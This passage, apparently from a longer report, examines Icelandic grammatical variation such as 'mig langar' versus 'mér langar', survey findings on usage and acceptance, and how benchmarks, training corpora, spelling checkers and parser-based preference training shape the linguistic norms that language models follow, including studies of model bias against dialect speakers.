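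The link with class almost disappeared once the researchers took schooling and parents' education into account, so the apparent effect of class was mostly an effect of education. All four factors together explained only 20 percent of the variation between children. The figure for school performance needs some caution because it rests on teachers' ratings, and a teacher who dislikes *mér langar* may give lower ratings to children who say it.

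Schools had tried to stamp out the dative partly to reduce inequality between social groups. The 1984 article argues that they failed and may have made the inequality worse, because the choice of pronoun became a marker of education. It calls this speculation and asks for more research. If the article is right, a chatbot that wrote *mér langar* in somebody's job application could mislead the employer about the applicant's schooling.

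These differences make it hard to tell a model to write "the way Icelanders do". A 15-year-old boy on the south coast and a 70-year-old woman in central Reykjavík probably follow different norms, and each may follow yet another in a formal letter.

### Choosing a form and accepting it

The fill-in-the-gap test forces people to pick one form, but the 2005–07 survey also showed them whole sentences and asked whether each was natural and something they could easily say. With *langa*, 88.3 percent accepted the accusative and 68.2 percent accepted the dative, according to Þráinsson. Only 19.2 percent chose the dative when they had to fill the gap. The two acceptance rates add up to 156.5 percent, so at least 56.5 percent of the participants must have accepted both forms rather than considering one right and the other wrong.

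Þráinsson had considered that people might be too embarrassed to admit to "dative sickness" when asked directly. In that case, fewer people would have accepted the dative than chose it when filling a gap in a text, but more people accepted it. Perhaps people tolerate the dative in others more than they use it themselves. Or perhaps filling a gap feels like a school test, so they give the answer they were taught.

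Recorded conversation has neither problem, but there is little of it, and any one verb rarely appears in it. In a corpus of spoken Icelandic, Svavarsdóttir found one speaker who used the accusative with *langa* 19 times and the dative once. Another used the accusative twice and the dative and nominative once each. These counts are too small to estimate how common the dative is in speech, but they confirm that the same person can use both.

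Edited text is the easiest source to collect in bulk, but it is the least helpful for learning how speakers use the language and what they think of its norms. Usage counts from newspapers partly reflect proofreaders' corrections. Blogs and comments have a different limitation, which is that the people who write them are not representative of the country's population.

Þráinsson also advises researchers to discard answers from "unreliable speakers" such as language specialists, because the surveys are meant to capture ordinary speakers' intuitions. A company that wants its model to write standard Icelandic can reasonably hire linguists to rate it, but their ratings would be poor evidence of what most people find natural.

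In the survey, more respondents accepted an accusative subject with *hlakka til*, "look forward to", than the standard nominative, as in *ég hlakka til*. While 59.7 percent accepted the accusative, 48.6 percent accepted the nominative and 44.2 percent the dative, which is just as nonstandard as the accusative.

Faroese, the main language of the self-governing Faroe Islands, is related to Icelandic but is changing in a different direction. It has almost no accusative subjects left, and with some verbs the nominative is now replacing the dative. With *dáma*, "like", 86.6 percent of Faroese participants accepted the dative and 54.5 percent the nominative, so at least 41 percent accepted both. A model that applied Icelandic patterns to Faroese would get the direction of change wrong.

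### Common forms outside the standard

Dative substitution is the most notorious departure from the Icelandic standard, but Rögnvaldsson lists nine others. He considers all ten harmless and thinks accepting them would not damage the grammar or cut Icelanders off from older texts.

| Common form | Standard form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *mér langar* | *mig langar* | "I want" |
| *við hvorn annan* | *hvor við annan* | "with each other" |
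| *hjá sitthvorri* | *sinn hjá hvorri* | "each with a different one" |
| *ef hann sé heima* | *ef hann er heima* | "if he is at home" |
| *eins og mamma sín* | *eins og mamma hennar* | "like her mother" |
| *vegna lagningu* | *vegna lagningar* | "because of the laying" |
| *það var hrint mér* | *mér var hrint* | "I was pushed" |
| *rétta upp hendi* | *rétta upp hönd* | "raise a hand" |
| *ég er ekki að skilja þetta* | *ég skil þetta ekki* | "I don't understand this" |
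| *báðir tónleikarnir* | *hvorir tveggja tónleikarnir* (?) | "both the concerts" |

The question mark reflects Rögnvaldsson's doubt about the last standard form. He writes that many people use each of the forms on the left, and that in many cases they are surely a majority of the nation. This is an experienced observer's judgement, not a count. Linguists who have counted found mixed results. Most people accept the dative with *langa*, but only a minority choose it.

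In 1999–2000, Sigríður Sigurjónsdóttir and Joan Maling asked 1,700 teenagers and 200 adults about the construction in *það var hrint mér*, which linguists call the new passive. Þráinsson gives their results for a sentence meaning "I was asked to wash up". Only 7 percent of the adults accepted the new form, against 47 percent of teenagers in inner Reykjavík and 73 percent of teenagers elsewhere. Teenagers whose parents had less education were also more likely to accept it. Those teenagers are now around forty or older, and if they kept the form, far more adults may accept it today. But they may also have dropped it, as many of their elders did with the dative.

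Rögnvaldsson, in *Um utanaðkomandi aðstæður íslenskrar málþróunar* (2016), gives more examples of avoiding the genitive, such as *til drottningu* for *til drottningar*, "to the queen". He points out that it often seems to be chance which changes become standard. In a book of homilies from about 1200, *langa* takes a nominative subject, so neither *mig* nor *mér* is the oldest recorded form. A manuscript of *Njáls saga* from about 1300 has the genitive *föðurs*, "father's", now considered an error.

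Some changes have gone much further than dative substitution but attracted far less attention. In standard Icelandic, "the boat drifted ashore" is *bátinn rak á land*, with "the boat" in the accusative. In 2001, 57.2 percent of the 11-year-olds chose the nominative and 33.4 percent the accusative. In the later survey, 59.7 percent of 15-year-olds and 41.7 percent of people aged 65–70 accepted the nominative. Eythórsson and Thráinsson note that discussions of the standard very rarely mention this change.

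*Changing Variation* (Guðmundsdóttir, Nowenstein and Sigurjónsdóttir 2019) reports an even clearer case from an online survey that 4,545 people answered within nine hours. Participants came through social media, so the sample isn't representative, but that can't easily explain the result. The traditional case with *daga uppi*, "perish", is again the accusative. Among people over 40, 96.4 percent chose the nominative and only 2.7 percent the accusative. Among 13–16-year-olds, 5.8 percent chose the accusative and 16.4 percent the dative, which linguists had thought impossible with such verbs.

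A developer who always followed majority usage would write *mig langar*, as the standard requires, but depart from tradition with *daga uppi*. Complaints about grammar do not reliably show where usage has changed.

### Coined words and loanwords

The case of a pronoun rarely affects whether a reader understands a sentence, but an unfamiliar coined word can. Icelandic speakers have adopted the coined word *tölva* ("computer") so fully that hardly anyone would now think of it as a proposal. Facebook's Icelandic version used the established verb *líka* for "like", but according to Nowenstein, speakers did not widely adopt it and took up the loan verb *læka* instead.

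Grammar may be part of the reason. *Líka* takes a dative subject, as in *mér líkar*, and in Icelandic a dative subject cannot be someone acting deliberately. Clicking a button is deliberate, so a verb with a nominative subject fits better. People say *ég læka*, and when they do use *líka* for the button, they give it a nominative subject too. This is one word on one website, but it shows that a foreign company can display a native word to a whole country every day without getting people to use it.

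Loanwords that last usually take on Icelandic grammar. Rögnvaldsson gives the example of the neuter noun *snapp*, from Snapchat, whose plural *snöpp* has the same vowel change as native nouns. The verb *gúgla*, "to google", is just as well established and takes ordinary Icelandic endings. A few adjectives, such as *næs* and *kúl*, usually stay uninflected. People often cite words like these as proof that the language is deteriorating. Rögnvaldsson sees little harm in loanwords that adapt, and notes that much teenage slang soon goes out of date.

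Loanwords can also raise new questions about case. In the 2005–07 survey, 91.3 percent accepted an accusative object with *faxa*, "to fax", and 23.8 percent accepted a dative one. An earlier study by the linguist Jóhanna Barðdal, which Nowenstein cites, found dative objects with 36 percent of 107 borrowed verbs. The choice between *mig* and *mér* can reappear too. *Kreifa*, from English "crave", mostly takes a nominative subject, but Nowenstein quotes one writer who used the accusative and another who used the dative. A standard that took shape in the 19th century can't settle such questions directly, so a model has to extend it by analogy or follow usage.

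### What speakers think of the standard

Many people drop the dative as they grow up, which suggests that they take the standard seriously, though the surveys did not ask them why. Another hint comes from *leiðast*, "be bored", which takes the dative in the standard language. In 2001, 8 percent of the 11-year-olds chose the accusative with it, as did 9.6 percent of the 15-year-olds in the later survey. Eythórsson and Thráinsson suggest that some of these children had learned to avoid the dative with *langa* and *vanta* and then avoided it where it was correct. Another linguist, Anton Karl Ingason, has a different explanation. If Eythórsson and Thráinsson are right, those children respected a rule they had not mastered. A model whose testers kept correcting *mér* to *mig* might make the same mistake.

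People can also endorse a form without using it much. In 2001 only a third of the 11-year-olds chose the standard accusative for the drifting boat, but a few years later 57.4 percent of 15-year-olds accepted it as natural. The tests and age groups differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, asking people only which forms are acceptable would make both standard and nonstandard forms look more widely used than asking them to produce a sentence would.

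*Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (Milano, Plum and colleagues, 2026) examines what people in Luxembourg write about their language when nobody has asked them. Luxembourgish has about 400,000 speakers and has been an official language only since 1984, alongside French and German. The researchers searched 1.4 million reader comments on the website of the broadcaster RTL for expressions such as "our language" and "mother tongue". They found about 16,000 matching comments and drew 150 at random. Two of the researchers then sorted the 703 sentences in this sample by hand, agreeing on 78 percent before discussing the rest.

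The largest group, 125 sentences, was about the status of the country's languages and how people see them. Another 121 were about who is responsible for the state of Luxembourgish. One commenter wrote that Luxembourgers have only themselves to blame if people who commute from abroad don't speak it. Smaller groups were about the survival of the language (72), what newcomers must do to belong (63) and national identity (49). The remaining 273 fitted none of these groups. So most of the opinions were about who uses Luxembourgish and where, the kind of worry that Kristján Árnason called the domain problem.

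Luxembourgers may still care about correct grammar or loanwords. The researchers had fixed their five categories in advance, and none was about correctness, so a complaint about somebody's grammar did not clearly fit any of them. Milano and colleagues left the commenters' spelling unchanged. Luxembourgish has no fully established standard, and they reasoned that following or ignoring the spelling rules could itself express a view about the language.

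## What tests show about the norms models follow

Surveys can establish what Icelanders say and accept, but to test what a model writes, developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Whoever writes the answers to a language benchmark has to decide what counts as good Icelandic. In 2025, researchers at the Árni Magnússon Institute took every answer for one benchmark from the official spelling rules, and for another they tried to leave out whatever speakers disagree on. Neither benchmark can show whether a model writes *mig langar* or *mér langar*.

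### The spelling rules as a test

In *Playing by the Rules*, Ármannsson, Hafsteinsson and colleagues (2025) turned Iceland's spelling rules, which bind only schools and public bodies, into a benchmark called IceStaBS:SP. One member of the team had helped to write the current rules. The team divided them into 247 points and prepared three short texts for each, 741 in total. Each text breaks the rules once, and a checking tool passes only if its correction matches the prescribed version exactly. Most Icelanders pronounce *hvar*, "where", with a *k* sound at the start, but a tool has to spell it with *hv*.

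The best of the ten tools, a neural network from the company Miðeind, fully corrected 46.42 percent of the texts. None of the ten corrected any of the nine texts on semicolons and brackets. Under the rules, a semicolon marks a stronger break than a comma but a weaker one than a full stop, which is hard to apply without some grasp of what the sentences mean. Skrambi, a simple rule-based program that did poorly overall, corrected all 21 texts on vowels before *ng* and *nk*.

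All ten tools were spelling and grammar checkers, including the ones in Microsoft Word and Google Docs, in versions from 2024 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how well a chatbot spells. But a checker can change a model's Icelandic before readers see it. *Miðeind at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task and Terminology Translation Task* (Ingólfsdóttir, Jónsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's translation service, Erlendur. A general-purpose language model writes the Icelandic, and Miðeind's own correction model then corrects it, mostly fixing wrong inflections and odd prepositions. If the second model changed *mér* to *mig*, the customer wouldn't know that the first had written *mér*.

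### Grammar on which speakers agree

In *An Icelandic Linguistic Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Ármannsson, Ingimundarson and Sigurðsson (2025) tested chat models on 1,160 items they wrote by hand. They aimed to include only items on which native speakers should agree unanimously. Most are yes-or-no questions in English about whether an Icelandic sentence or compound word is well formed. The team also asked whether the same sentence was incorrect, to catch models that tend to say yes. In other items, the model must supply a missing pronoun or the past tense of an invented verb. Another 28 items test the case of subjects, but the team deliberately left out *mér langar* and *mig langar* because it did not want to test command of the standard.

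The best model in October 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.24 percent, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o with 72.59. The weakest, a compressed version of the Swedish model GPT-SW3, scored 43.02. The benchmark's breakdown lists 962 items with only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get about 41 percent.

The team also had the two strongest models translate sentences such as "María is a good driver". The Icelandic adjective must agree with the masculine noun *bílstjóri*, "driver", even though María is a woman. Claude got 68.2 percent of these sentences right and GPT-4o 63.6 percent. The mistakes are wrong in both standard and everyday Icelandic, so they have no bearing on the dispute between the two.

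Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the scores only describe models from 2024. The tests have stayed in use longer. *Beyond IceBERT*, which introduced a new family of Icelandic models in October 2026, still reports scores on judging sentence acceptability and finding errors in proofread texts, both kinds of task already used in 2025.

A later result for Irish also suggests that the grammar of small languages remained difficult for models. For *Irish-BLiMP* (2025), fluent speakers wrote 1,020 pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, that differ in a single grammatical feature. GPT-5, the best model, chose the correct sentence in 73.5 percent of pairs, compared with 90.1 percent for fluent speakers.

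The team based the pairs partly on grammar reference works, and fluent speakers disagreed with the answer key about one time in ten. Some of those disagreements must be slips, but others may reflect usage that the reference works don't allow. A model that scored 100 percent would follow the answer key more closely than the speakers do.

### How to test *mig* and *mér* directly

A researcher could easily test the coffee sentence directly. They could have a model complete the gap-filling story that Ásta Svavarsdóttir gave to schoolchildren in 1980, and repeat this a few hundred times. Icelanders use the dative less with "I" than with "she", so the test should include a version of the story with each pronoun. The researcher could also ask for a letter to a ministry and a text message to a friend, without mentioning grammar, and count the forms in each.

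Asking a model whether *mér langar* is correct would be a poor way to find out whether it uses the phrase. Þráinsson found that far more Icelanders accept the dative than choose it, and a model's judgments could also differ from its usage, perhaps in the other direction. A model trained on many complaints about "dative sickness" might label *mér langar* as wrong and still write it.

Linguists disagree about how to test language models. As Ármannsson and colleagues explain, some ask models for judgements, as they would ask people. Others argue that only the probabilities a model assigns to competing sentences show what it has learned. For *mig* and *mér*, the probabilities would be better evidence because they determine how often users see each form. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give outsiders little or no access to them, so the Icelandic team asked the models questions instead.

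### Bad Icelandic in the tests

In October 2025, two public leaderboards ranked models by their Icelandic, one run by Miðeind and the other by EuroEval, a European project. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) examined samples from twelve tests associated with these leaderboards. Three of the researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, labelled each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. "Flawed" meant mistakes in spelling, grammar or vocabulary, and "severely flawed" covered wrong answers and obviously poor machine translation.

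The table shows five tests with machine-generated Icelandic that nobody had checked item by item. HellaSwag tests common sense, MMLU and ARC consist of American exam and school questions, and MultiWikiQA has questions about Wikipedia articles.

| Test | Source of the Icelandic items | Items sampled | Valid items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag-IS | machine translation | 250 | none |
| MMLU-IS | machine translation | 28 | under 10% |
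| ARC-IS (EuroEval) | machine translation | 112 | 20% |
| MultiWikiQA-IS | written by a language model | 250 | under 50% |
| ARC-Challenge-IS (Miðeind) | machine translation, Icelandic names | 112 | 55% |

Miðeind's version of ARC mistakenly calls Louis Pasteur "Louis Guðmundsson", presumably because somebody instructed the model to give people Icelandic names. One of EuroEval's questions consists of the word *gös*, "gases", 399 times in a row. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced both translations of ARC, so the large difference in quality must come from how people used it.

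Tests that people had translated or corrected were generally much better. The researchers found no severely flawed items in the Icelandic WinoGrande, a test of common sense that human translators had adapted to Iceland. The exception was Belebele, a reading test whose makers say they used only expert translators. In one question, a list of countries includes *kalkúnn* (turkey, the bird) instead of *Tyrkland* (Turkey, the country). No fluent translator would make that mistake, and the researchers suspect that somebody used machine translation.

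The three annotators knew which tests came from a machine, which may have made them stricter. They also agreed rather poorly on HellaSwag, MMLU and EuroEval's ARC. For HellaSwag this hardly matters, because they disagreed only about whether items were flawed or severely flawed, and none of them found a valid item. They left out two tests that members of the team had helped to make, including the 1,160-item benchmark.

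### How a test becomes a norm

Developers publish benchmark scores and also use them to decide which version of a model to keep. The answer key therefore influences the Icelandic the model writes, so a bad test can affect that Icelandic as well as mislead customers.

EuroEval's grammar test could lead developers to choose models that share proofreaders' taste. It uses sentences from the Icelandic Error Corpus, a collection of texts corrected by proofreaders, and treats every sentence with a correction as ungrammatical. But many of the corrections are matters of taste. In a sample of 250 sentences, Ingimundarson and colleagues found 39 in which the proofreader had changed only the style. On that sample, a version of a model that judged grammar perfectly would accept those 39 sentences and score 84.4 percent. A version that shared the proofreaders' taste would score 100 percent, and the developer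 would keep it. The proofreaders worked independently and were not always consistent, and nobody had asked them to set a standard for language models.

The corpus also sorts corrections into grammar, spelling, style, vocabulary and coherence, so a developer can leave out the style corrections, as Miðeind seems to have done. Leaving them out would not settle disputes about grammar. If a proofreader had changed *mér langar* to *mig langar*, the test would count *mér langar* as an error, and a model could raise its score by rejecting a form that most Icelanders accept.

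ScaLA, another grammar test on EuroEval's list, has a different hidden norm. Its maker took Icelandic sentences as correct and created wrong ones by deleting a word or swapping two neighbouring words. He checked the method only on a sample of Danish. Most of the Icelandic sentences come from transcripts of speeches in Alþingi, so parliamentary speech counts as correct by definition. So do the clerk's notes in the transcripts. One "correct" sentence is interrupted by *Forseti hringir*, "Speaker rings", which records the speaker of parliament ringing the bell. Another sentence, counted as wrong because a word was deleted, is just as good as the original.

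A test can also reward forms that hardly exist. GAMBIT+, a test of gender bias in programs that score machine translations, needs pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of an occupation. That works in Italian, with *il professore* and *la professoressa*, but Icelandic mostly uses one masculine noun for everyone. In an earlier study that Ingimundarson and colleagues cite, 381 of 394 Icelandic occupation terms were masculine. Claude wrote the Icelandic pairs and invented the missing feminine forms, such as *rithöfundarkona* for a female writer. The test treats different scores for the two versions as a sign of bias, so a program would look fairer if it accepted the invented word than if it rightly marked it down.

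Nobody has shown that any of this changed a particular model's Icelandic. Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure how much the flaws affect the rankings, and a test in which a fifth of the items are bad may still separate strong models from weak ones. Ingimundarson and colleagues argue that such a test is still harmful once developers optimise for it, and that the danger is greatest in small languages. That seems right, at least for tests of grammar, because a factual error, such as a wrong answer about rainfall in Nevada, would teach a model little about Icelandic.

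### Translationese

Much of the bad Icelandic in these tests is translationese, which models produce even when nobody has asked them to translate. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) distinguishes two kinds: sentences whose whole structure comes from the source language, and single phrases translated too literally. In both cases every word may be correct.

Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for translationese in German, Spanish, Greek, Pashto and English. They first trained a classifier, a program that here told original texts from human translations, using features such as function words, sentence length and the order of word classes. Its accuracy was above 99 percent in every language except Pashto, where it was 87.5 percent. They then applied it to texts that two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash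 and Llama 3.3, had written directly in each language.

The classifier found some translationese in English and considerably more in the other four languages. A model writing in English is presumably not translating from English, so part of what the classifier detects must be a general machine style. The higher levels in the other languages are better evidence of English influence. Both models are now old, and the study did not include a language as small as Icelandic.

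Polish has far more speakers than Icelandic, but *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a government-funded family of Polish models, examines English influence on texts more closely. Native speakers gave models tasks of their own choosing and compared the answers. The most prominent fault was transfer from English, in formatting, punctuation and phrases that Poles don't use. The body of the models' emails was in correct Polish, but the opening and closing followed English conventions, with formulas translated word for word.

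This norm matches neither the Polish standard nor what Poles write to each other, and Poles had no say in it. A spelling or grammar checker would probably accept such an email, because each sentence is grammatical. Kocoń and colleagues conclude that native speakers have to judge models on realistic tasks, since only they notice correct text that nobody would write.

The team also had four models write ten essays each for the Polish school-leaving exam, and experts sorted the mistakes by type. The table leaves out factual mistakes.

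| Model | Word choice | Word formation | Syntax | Inflection | Style | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| PLLuM-8x7B | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Bielik-11B (Polish) | 4 | 0 | 19 | 1 | 6 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6 | 4 | 24 | 2 | 8 | 44 |

Syntax, which here includes word order, accounts for 61 of the 100 mistakes and inflection for only four. A benchmark that tested only inflection would therefore have missed nearly all the mistakes in these essays. The typology has no category for English influence, so the counts don't show how many of the 61 were translationese.

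The American model GPT-4 made the fewest mistakes, but it did not mention any works of Polish literature, although the exam requires this. Its essays had no references to Polish culture, while PLLuM's had 16. A Polish teacher might have found GPT-4's essays the most foreign despite their correctness.

Automatic scoring may not catch these problems. Kocoń and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, the model that made the most mistakes in the essays, to judge the language of other models' answers. It rated the smaller Llama-3.1-8B's answers at least as correct as a reference answer 95 percent of the time, slightly more often than a PLLuM model's (93.4 percent). The tasks and some of the model versions differed from those in the essay test, so this doesn't prove that one Llama model fails to detect another's mistakes. But Llama's ratings of correctness matched those of human judges only 83 percent of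 the time, and the team warns that automatic judges are unreliable about language.

### Newer models with worse Icelandic

Newer models do not always write better Icelandic. In 2025 the company Miðeind found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, wrote better Icelandic than its 2025 successor, Claude 4. Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues therefore built Erlendur on the older model, although it was close to retirement. They note that models in general still produced ungrammatical sentences and made-up words in Icelandic.

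Part of their evidence is Miðeind's own leaderboard, which includes the machine-translated version of ARC. A translation contest held the same year, with separate rankings, supports the same conclusion. In translation from English into Icelandic, a human translator came first, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro second and Erlendur third, narrowly ahead of GPT-4.1. Claude 4 came somewhere between eighth and tenth. This isn't a clean comparison of the two Claudes, because Erlendur adds dictionary searches and a grammar checker to Claude 3.5, and nobody entered Claude 3.5 alone. Still, Miðeind had a commercial reason to choose well, and it moved Erlendur to Gemini after the contest.

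Similarly, but on a smaller scale, Miðeind's March 2024 correction model did worse on the spelling benchmark than the December 2023 version. Developers who improve a model in one respect can easily make it worse in another, and a foreign company may not notice if the model's Icelandic gets worse.

For a school or ministry, this means that an update can suddenly change the norms a model follows. Older models get some details wrong too. Claude 3.5 could not produce the closing quotation marks that Icelandic uses, so Miðeind had it write French quotation marks and replaced them afterward.

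Miðeind also found a way to avoid defaulting to one gender. English "I'm worried" becomes *ég er áhyggjufullur* if a man is speaking and *ég er áhyggjufull* if a woman is, and the speaker's gender is often unclear from the text. For transcribed speech in the contest, the company instructed the model to write *áhyggjufull(ur)*. This is fine on a form but clumsy in a story, and a similar form such as *m(ig/ér) langar* would be hard to use in a letter.

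### How models judge speakers

Models now rank people's writing, such as job applications and school essays, as well as producing text themselves. A model that can write two varieties of a language well could still rate people who use one of them lower. Sociolinguists use the term "standard language ideology" for the belief that one variety is inherently more correct than the others. Two studies suggest that models reproduce the attitudes associated with this belief.

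Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, gave ten models descriptions of two writers, one who used standard German and one who used a dialect. They named the dialect in some prompts and in others only showed a passage in it, next to the same passage in standard German. The passages came from 350 Wikipedia articles in seven varieties, including Bavarian and Low German.

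In the first task, each model had to assign adjectives such as "scholarly" and "illiterate" to either the dialect writer or the standard writer. The bias score is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype, plus the same share for the standard writer, minus 1. If both shares are 80 percent, the score is 0.6. A score of 0 means no pattern, and 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time. On education, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 when it saw only the passages.

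In the second task, the models made decisions, such as which writer to send to a job stall for psychiatrists and which to one for farmworkers. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, sent writers with a named dialect to the jobs that require less education so consistently that it scored 0.93. All but three of the 120 combinations of model, trait and type of prompt showed significant bias. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones in the same family.

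Resemblance to bad spelling does not fully explain why the models rated dialect writers poorly. Bui and colleagues tested this by scrambling words and letters in the standard passages. On almost every trait, the models rated the dialect writers worse than the writers of the scrambled text.

The models always had to choose between two people, so even a very slight preference can produce a score near 1 if the model follows it every time. The scores therefore show how consistent the bias is, not how much a dialect writer would lose in a realistic setting where the model also sees a CV.

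Straattaal, "street language", is a way of speaking Dutch that arose among young people in multicultural cities, with words such as *doekoe* for "money" (standard Dutch *geld*). In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) had seven models match Straattaal and standard words with names like Mohamed or Thomas. On the same scale from −1 to 1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 0.80, but Qwen3-30B scored only 0.05. Forty Dutch people who did a shorter version of the task scored 0.84.

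Linking *doekoe* with Mohamed is not in itself a prejudice, since many Straattaal words come from the languages of migrant families. The results on social class are more troubling. The people in the study rated Straattaal about 36 points lower in class than standard Dutch on a 100-point scale, and the gap was more than 40 points for six of the seven models.

The models' attitudes also depended heavily on the instructions. When Oldenhof and colleagues told them to answer as somebody who uses Straattaal, the models rated Straattaal more favourably than standard Dutch. The researchers doubt that the matching task reveals unconscious attitudes, even in people, because many participants plainly saw the pattern and sorted the words to fit it. Whether a model's attitude is unconscious makes little difference to somebody whose application it has read.

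These studies tested whole dialects and striking vocabulary, while *mér langar* differs from *mig langar* only in the case of the pronoun, and most Icelanders accept it. The difference may be too small to affect how a model rates a writer. But in Iceland the form is linked with less schooling, and some of the strongest bias in the German study concerned education. Giving models two job applications that differ only in *mig* and *mér* would show whether they have learned this link.

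### New words

A language council that recommends a coined word needs models to know it. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) measured whether models know new words in Korean, which is not a small language but produces a great many of them. They collected 4,271 new words, dated each one, and compared the dates with each model's training data cutoff. Most of the words come from ordinary speakers and the media rather than a council. *Gapbunssa*, for example, means a sudden awkward silence and takes one syllable from each of three words.

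On average, the 13 commercial models could define 34.7 percent of the words from before their training cutoff but only 11.1 percent of those from after it. When Kim and colleagues added one sentence that used the word, the models could define 31.2 percent of the later words. Five models that the team followed year by year could define only 13 to 30 percent of the words that appeared in the last year of their own training data. Letting models search the web helped but did not close the gap.

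If Icelandic works the same way, most models will lack a newly coined word for some time, however good it is. Until then, they will use the English word or invent another, and readers may get used to that before they see the new Icelandic one.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether models can coin words. An Icelandic version of the test would give a model the two words behind *tölva*, "computer", and check whether it produces *tölva*. The commercial models produced the exact Korean word 37.4 percent of the time. Even when they didn't, they usually combined the parts the way people had. Across all the models, the method of combining them matched in 82 percent of cases.

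Models coined words differently from people when they talked only to each other. The team had groups of four copies of a model chat in a simulated community, then checked whether they had come to share a new word. Abbreviations made up 32 percent of the new words in these groups, against 16 percent of the words people had coined for the same things. But the team ran only 25 of these simulations per model, and the instructions included reminders of ways to form words, which affected the outcome.

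Models seem able to build words by native methods when given the parts, but they don't reliably do so in ordinary use, even where a good word already exists. In Miðeind's version of ARC, "bi-flagellate" (having two whip-like tails) became *tvíflagella*, which is half English and not a word. The Icelandic term is *tvísvipa*, from *svipa*, "whip". In EuroEval's version, the English term is untranslated.

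Vocabulary is easier to correct from outside the model than grammar. Before Erlendur translates a text from English into Icelandic, it looks up key words in an English–Icelandic dictionary and passes the results to the model. Customers can add their own glossaries. Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues find that this helps fill gaps in the model's vocabulary, provided someone has listed the right word.

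## How training gives a model one norm rather than another

A developer can let the original training text determine whether a model favours *mig langar* or *mér langar*, or train the model further to favour one of them. Either way, somebody selected the text or wrote the rules, though often without considering this particular choice.

### The Icelandic in the training text

Most of the Icelandic that developers can easily collect was written by people who had to satisfy an editor or a supervisor. *A Warm Start and a Clean Crawled Corpus* (Snæbjarnarson, Símonarson and colleagues, 2022) lists the texts used to train IceBERT, an Icelandic model that analyses text but does not generate it.

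| Source | Tokens (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic Gigaword Corpus | 1,388 | 52% |
| Web pages from the .is domain | 824 | 31% |
| Student theses | 367 | 14% |
| Other news articles | 76 | 3% |
| Medical library, e-books and sagas | 9.5 | under 1% |

The Gigaword Corpus once consisted mostly of news, legal documents and other copy-edited text, but its compilers have since added some literature, social media and forum posts. Training on this mixture will expose a model to *mig langar* far more often than a teenager hears it.

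The web pages are more varied. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues started with 687 gigabytes of pages and kept 4.9 after removing menus, other languages and duplicates. None of these steps checks grammar. Nearly a third of the distinct words on the web pages do not occur in the Gigaword Corpus, though many of those are probably names and misspellings. Models trained only on the web pages did about as well as models trained only on the Gigaword Corpus in tasks such as labelling parts of speech. Developers may therefore be able to add more everyday Icelandic to the mixture without making the model worse, at least at that sort of task.

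Many developers also filter web text by how closely it resembles writing they consider good, such as encyclopedia articles. Such a filter would probably discard more *mér langar* than *mig langar*. If common errors stay in, a tool can treat them as correct, as Miðeind found when building its checker, GreynirCorrect (Óladóttir, Arnardóttir and colleagues, 2022, *Developing a Spell and Grammar Checker for Icelandic Using an Error Corpus*). The checker uses a table of how often three-word sequences occur in a sample of the Gigaword Corpus. In the first version of the table, some very common errors were more frequent than the correct forms, so the checker marked the correct forms as mistakes and suggested the errors. For the final table, the team left out sources they expected to be poorly proofread and corrected misspelt words in the rest.

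Correcting the text was clearly right for a spelling checker. But a language model trained on the uncorrected text would have learned the frequencies in it and so followed usage, while one trained on the corrected text would have followed the standard.

### A parser in place of human raters

Preference training needs a way to tell which of two answers is better. Volunteers judged this for GPT-4's Icelandic. *SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. It covers Danish, Norwegian Bokmål and Icelandic, mainly with GPT-SW3-1.3B, a small Nordic model. Only 2.7 percent of the model's training text was Icelandic, and it often chose the wrong grammatical case.

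The Icelandic parser, Greynir, also comes from Miðeind and is the basis of the company's checker. It has a handwritten grammar and returns no analysis if no combination of rules fits a sentence. A wrong case ending is often enough to cause this.

The procedure starts with 20,000 sentences of modern Icelandic, all of which Greynir can parse. The model receives the first four to six tokens of a sentence and writes 16 continuations, and a formula gives each one a score, called a reward. The continuation with the highest reward becomes the preferred one. The rejected continuation is the one whose reward is closest to two standard deviations below the average, a rule meant to avoid picking complete gibberish. The software drops the pair if the two rewards differ by less than 0.15. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model on the remaining pairs, making the preferred continuation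 more probable relative to the rejected one.

The Icelandic reward is

R = 0.8(0.5 + 0.5·c·s̄) + 0.2·m

where *c* is the share of the continuation's sentences that Greynir can parse, *s̄* is the average quality of those parses, and *m* is the variety of the vocabulary. Greynir gives every parse a score *s*, adding points for common constructions and deducting them for rare ones. The formula converts this to a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−s/50)), so a score of 50 becomes 0.73. For *m*, the software slides a window of 20 words along the text and averages the share of different words in it. If Greynir cannot parse any sentence in the continuation, the formula no longer applies and R is −1.

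Suppose the model has to continue *Ég fór inn af því að*, "I went inside because", and writes *mig langaði í kaffi*, "I wanted coffee". If the sentence parses with a score of 50 and *m* is 0.9, then R = 0.8(0.5 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.73) + 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.87. A continuation with a case form that Greynir cannot parse gets −1. The gap of 1.87 is more than twelve times the difference the software requires.

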